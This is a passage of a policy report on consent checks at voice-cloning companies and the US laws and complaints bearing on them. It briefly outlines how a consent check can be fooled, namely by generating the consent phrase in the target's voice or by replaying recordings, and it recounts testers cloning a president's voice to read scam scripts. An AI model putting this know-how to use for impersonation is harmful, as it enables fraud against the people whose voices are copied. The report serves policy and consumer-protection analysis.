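| Microsoft personal voice | Yes, naming speaker and company | Fixed, apart from the names | Yes | Optional | Unknown | Unknown |
| Descript, March 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Not needed, as the clone came from the consent recording | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
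| Hugging Face proposal | Yes, naming the model | Fresh | Not needed in the demonstration | Recommended | Speaker must consent | None described |

Resemble AI's check was stronger than ElevenLabs' check on instant clones, because a stranger couldn't pass it just by ticking a box. It was weaker than Speechify's new check, which uses a different phrase each time and definitely checks the words. In 2026, Speechify made the consent recording compulsory in its API, while Resemble AI's new instructions left it out.

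### What could still get through

Suppose a man wants to clone a podcaster's voice without asking her. If he reads the consent phrase himself, speaker matching should catch him. If he submits an old recording of her, requiring a new phrase should catch him because she never said those words. But if he uses another program to generate the phrase in her voice, the words will be right and the voice may be close enough to match. Hugging Face acknowledges this weakness in its gate. Requiring a live recording makes the fraud more awkward, but the Consumer Reports test showed that a microphone can't reliably distinguish a person from a recording.

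More speaker matching won't solve this, because a good clone sounds like the original speaker. A company could instead run a deepfake detector on each consent clip, but it would raise too many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 clips are synthetic, and the detector correctly classifies 98 percent of both real and synthetic clips. It would catch 98 of the fakes but also flag 198 clips from honest customers, so about two-thirds of the flagged clips would be genuine. Staff could review every flagged clip, but this would add to the company's costs.

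Speechify keeps the recording as evidence of consent, so if a forged one passed the check, the podcaster would have her voice cloned and would also have to dispute what sounds like her own agreement.

Faking consent has limited value to a fraudster, because anyone who can produce a convincing consent clip already has a working clone. They might still want a hosted service for better quality or convenience. Strict checks are therefore most useful against people who have a recording but no other cloning tool, and free models such as Chatterbox make that group smaller. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but thought it was still worth pressing American companies to protect people better.

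## What has Resemble AI asked of lawmakers, and what does the law require?

Resemble AI has asked US lawmakers for labels, watermarks, wider use of detection software and penalties for misuse. In its main public submissions, the company doesn't ask for a law requiring cloning companies to verify a speaker's consent, and no federal law specifically requires such a check. Companies can still face claims under consumer protection law, biometric privacy law and likeness laws, which give people control over the use of their voice, face or name. Those laws are less clear about when a company is responsible for a clone its customer made.

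### What Ahmed asked the Senate for

The April 2024 hearing was about election deepfakes, so most of Ahmed's proposals concerned elections. He backed proposed legislation to label AI-generated election content, and compared the labels to the disclaimers at the end of political adverts. He also wanted a public database of all such content and a campaign to teach voters about it.

He suggested building deepfake detection into widely used platforms, much as phones already filter spam. He also proposed a national task force of companies, agencies, academics and civil society groups to develop standards. He supported strict penalties for malicious use, including fines, and said broadcasters that knowingly spread AI misinformation could lose their licences.

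His most detailed proposal was for watermarking. Campaigns would watermark all election audio, including candidates' public statements, using technology "such as our Neural Speech Watermarker". A certification programme would set standards for watermarks, independent experts would regularly try to break them, and voters could check suspicious clips with an app or website.

Ahmed told the senators that watermarks would help voters distinguish voices "created with consent" from unauthorised deepfakes. A watermark can't do that by itself, because a fraudster who got past the consent check would also get watermarked audio. If campaigns also marked genuine speeches, the watermark would become a sign of authenticity. Voters could then be suspicious of any audio without one, but a voter's phone recording of a real rally wouldn't have one either.

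None of these recommendations would have required cloning companies to verify consent. Ahmed described Resemble AI's consent clip in the same testimony, but only as company policy. The hearing's focus on elections may partly explain the omission. The omission wasn't obviously self-serving, since Resemble AI already had a check and a legal requirement would have been a greater burden on rivals that relied on a ticked box.

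### Self-governance, a contest and two voluntary codes

Resemble AI made a similar case to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its undated comment, *RFI Related to NIST AI Executive order*, proposes a framework built from three of the company's own products: the watermark, the detector and a dashboard for analysing suspicious files. The company acknowledged that regulation might help overcome resistance from other cloning companies, but called "proactive self-governance" the most promising path.

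The comment doesn't mention the consent clip. It claims that the framework "prevents unauthorized cloning even internally", which is an overstatement because none of the three products stops someone from making a clone.

Ahmed also told the senators that Resemble AI had joined the Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. He didn't mention that the FTC had announced four winners eight days earlier and that Resemble AI wasn't among them. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) lists the three kinds of ideas the contest sought: preventing misuse, detecting it in real time and evaluating existing audio.

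Three small teams shared $35,000 in prize money, according to the FTC. One proposed a detector. Another, OriginStory, uses sensors in ordinary devices to measure signals from a speaker's throat and mouth during a recording, which could stop the kind of playback that got past Resemble AI's live capture. The third, DeFake, adds inaudible distortions to voice recordings to make them harder to clone, so people wouldn't have to rely on a cloning company to protect them. Pindrop Security, a larger company, won an award without prize money for its detector.

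According to Ahmed, Resemble AI had signed Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct by the time of the hearing. It has since signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, and says it is the only detection company to have done so. The EU's AI Act requires companies that generate synthetic audio to mark it in a way that software can recognise, and the code covers how to do this. Resemble AI signed as a provider of marking and detection technology, so its signature has little bearing on whether a speaker agreed to the cloning.

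The company also says it engages with policymakers on SB 942, a California law, but doesn't say what it has asked them for. Justin Brookman, director of technology policy at Consumer Reports, told a Senate subcommittee that the law requires generative AI products to embed hidden identifiers in their output and offer tools for detecting deepfakes (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025).

### A seller's case for its own products

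Laws like these create customers for Resemble AI, which sells both watermarking and detection. There is still a good public-interest case for its recommendations, because detection can help a bank or journalist even when a clone came from a free model with no consent check.

Consumer Reports, which sells neither watermarks nor tools that detect them, also recommends both, but alongside consent checks. Brookman conceded that criminals will remove hidden marks or use open-source tools, but he thought it was still worth requiring transparency from companies that obey the law.

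The certification and audits that Ahmed proposed would also have tested his own product. They would make it harder for any company to sell a weak watermark as a strong one.

### Could weak safeguards already be illegal?

Brookman argued in May 2025 that the law may already require cloning companies to take precautions. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes significant injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

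Cloning without a consent check fits the first two parts of this test well. A person whose voice a stranger copies may never have heard of the cloning service, so they can do little to avoid the harm. The third part is more contentious. Brookman said these tools had "limited positive use cases", although earlier in the same statement he said they had many legitimate uses, including audio editing, dubbing and narration. His argument doesn't depend on the tools having little value, because the FTC could compare a service that checks consent with one that doesn't, and most legitimate uses would still be possible with a check.

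Brookman's closest precedent is Qchex, an online service that let customers create cheques for any bank account number without proving they controlled the account. The FTC successfully sued it for failing to take reasonable precautions against fraud. Brookman also pointed to nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005, in which the FTC said companies had to anticipate how attackers might misuse their systems. A company only has to take cost-effective precautions, and it isn't automatically liable whenever a customer commits fraud.

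A consent check would matter a great deal under Section 5, even if a determined fraudster could get past it. Resemble AI's hosted service would have been easier to defend than those of the four rivals that relied on self-attestation. The free Chatterbox models are a harder case, because the company could argue that users would delete a consent check.

In *AI Voice Cloning Regulation* (Ahmed, 2026), Resemble AI acknowledged that companies may be liable for misuse if they don't implement reasonable safeguards.

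### What has the FTC done?

The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a public case against a voice-cloning company over weak consent checks. Brookman drew his precedents from other industries, which suggests he had no such case to cite in May 2025.

The FTC's impersonation rule took effect in April 2024 and bans people from posing as governments or businesses. It covers a caller who pretends to be from a bank, but not one who pretends to be someone's grandson. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to ban the impersonation of individuals, and to make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for unlawful impersonation. Under the second proposal, a consent check could help a cloning company show that it had no reason to suspect the customer. The FTC doesn't appear to have adopted either proposal.

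The Federal Trade Commission has also confirmed that its telemarketing rule applies to scam calls made with AI. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone calls, has its own consent rule for robocalls with synthetic voices. Ahmed explains that most such calls need prior consent from the person receiving them. The caller is liable for breaking the rule, and a consent clip from the person whose voice was cloned wouldn't satisfy it.

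The FTC's treatment of Rytr, an AI writing service, suggests that the agency has become less willing to pursue toolmakers. In 2024 it accused Rytr of offering a tool that could generate unlimited fake reviews, a case Brookman cited approvingly. In December 2025 it set aside its order against the company, following the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Even if the FTC wins a case against a cloning company, the company might not have to pay much. The FTC can't obtain financial penalties for most violations of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision limited its power to recover victims' money. Brookman reported that the agency had 1,221 staff for both consumer protection and competition work, down from 1,746 in 1979.

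### The complaint against Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27, accuses Speechify of unfair and deceptive practices. Law students at UCLA prepared it. It is addressed to attorneys general as well as the FTC because states can enforce their own consumer protection laws.

The testers found that Speechify Studio asked users to read a script aloud but accepted a recording of completely different words. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message from the fake 2024 robocalls. The service also read out scripts from known scams, including one in which a frightened grandchild begs for bail money. Neither the cloned voices nor the ready-made ones triggered a warning.

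The unfairness claim closely follows Brookman's reasoning. The Consumer Federation of America argues that better checks are affordable and Speechify had known about the problem since Consumer Reports investigated it. The deception claim is that the script and tick box falsely suggested to customers that Speechify was preventing unauthorised cloning.

The deception claim is weaker because, unlike the unfairness claim, it depends on how customers understood the script. Many may not have thought of it as a consent check. Cloning services may ask people to read a script just to get clear audio, and Speechify also let users upload a file instead.

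Deception could be a greater risk for a company that advertised its check, as Resemble AI did. Brookman said that Resemble AI required Consumer Reports' testers to speak a specific phrase. But the service accepted recorded audio, so unless the recording contained the phrase, Resemble AI may have failed to check the words, as Speechify did. Resemble AI could reply that its speaker matching was a real safeguard, even if it didn't stop every impostor.

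Speechify might defend itself with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Consumer Federation of America argues that this protection doesn't apply because Speechify's own software creates the cloned speech. If courts accepted that argument, other hosted cloning services would also have a weaker Section 230 defence.

The complaint asks regulators to act, and they can decline. Speechify introduced a stricter consent check in its API two months later.

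### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the federal NO FAKES Act

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act of 2024 gives people a right to control the use of their voice. Someone who knowingly uses another person's voice without permission can be liable, as can anyone who publishes it knowing the use is unauthorised. The act also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice without authorisation.

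A company with a working consent check could argue that its product's main purpose is authorised cloning. The check wouldn't protect a customer who submitted a forged consent clip, because a forgery isn't permission. The Consumer Federation of America alleges that Speechify violates the act. To make that claim under the software provision, the federation would have to show that the product's main purpose is unauthorised copying, which is difficult for a service with many ordinary uses.

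The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. It would make individuals and companies liable for distributing unauthorised digital copies of someone's voice or appearance, according to S&P Global (2026). Platforms would be liable if they hosted a copy knowing that the person hadn't consented. They could face penalties of up to $750,000 per copy if they didn't make a good-faith effort to remove it, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill exempts parody, news and documentaries, among other uses.

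Toolmakers would be liable only if they offered a product or service "primarily designed" to make unauthorised deepfakes. A consent check would again be useful evidence of the product's purpose. The liability of a customer who distributes cloned speech would depend largely on which uses the speaker had agreed to, and Resemble AI's consent sentence doesn't record them.

Brookman thought the 2025 version of the bill protected toolmakers too broadly, especially since it would override many state laws and could replace a stricter state rule with a weaker federal one. He also wanted more protection for people who are tricked or pressured into signing away their voice rights. The 2026 version fixes one fault he identified, by letting people challenge the removal of their content.

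The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. On September 30, Marsha Blackburn, who supports the bill, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz objected, citing concerns about free speech and satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Congress doesn't appear to have passed it since.

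The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, TikTok and YouTube support the bill, while the technology trade group NetChoice says it would encourage platforms to remove lawful content. Resemble AI doesn't appear to have taken a public position on this bill or the ELVIS Act. Its Senate testimony, NIST comment and current ethics page don't mention either.

Ahmed's January 2026 article doesn't name them either. It describes other federal measures, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, but doesn't advocate for any of them. It calls consent "the foundation of lawful voice cloning" and ends by inviting readers to request a product demonstration. The article combines legal guidance with marketing and doesn't commit the company to supporting a consent law.

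### The Lovo ruling

In 2025, a federal court in New York considered a case about a cloning company that itself used voices without permission. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) summarises the case. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers, to pseudonymous buyers who promised to use them only for internal, academic or test purposes. The buyers were from Lovo, which sold clones of the two voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman.

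Lovo asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling decided which claims could continue, not whether Lovo was liable. The actors could pursue claims for breach of contract and for violations of New York's consumer protection law and its civil rights law, which bans the unauthorised use of someone's voice for advertising or trade.

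The actors had less success with their federal claims. The judge let Sage continue with a copyright claim over Lovo's use of her actual recording in its marketing, but dismissed the copyright claims over the cloned speech. Copyright in a recording doesn't cover new audio that imitates the voice. The judge also dismissed the claim about training Lovo's model on the recordings, but allowed the actors to refile it with more detail. Their federal trademark and false advertising claims also failed.

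The civil rights claims have a one-year time limit, but Skadden notes that Lovo arguably copied the voices again each time its model generated a clip. A company therefore can't assume that an unauthorised clone is safe to sell after a year.

Lovo made and sold these clones itself, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a company is liable when a customer uploads a stranger's voice. Speaker matching wouldn't have helped the actors, because the recordings were of their own voices. Resemble AI's consent statement might have warned them that the buyers planned more than they had admitted, because it mentions creating a synthetic version of the speaker's voice. But it wouldn't have recorded the ban on commercial use that Lovo allegedly broke.

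### Illinois's biometric privacy law

Illinois comes closer to requiring consent before cloning. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act, companies must give people written notice and get their consent before collecting a voiceprint. People can sue companies that don't, and they don't have to show that anyone used the clone for fraud. Ahmed warned that the law creates significant risks for voice-cloning companies.

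Resemble AI's own consent check may conflict with this law. The software had to make a speaker embedding from the customer's recordings before it could tell whether the consent clip matched. If the customer had uploaded someone else's voice and a court treated the embedding as a voiceprint, the company would have collected that person's biometric data before learning that the person hadn't agreed. Its contracts made customers responsible for obtaining consent, but the person recorded never signed those contracts and could still sue the company.
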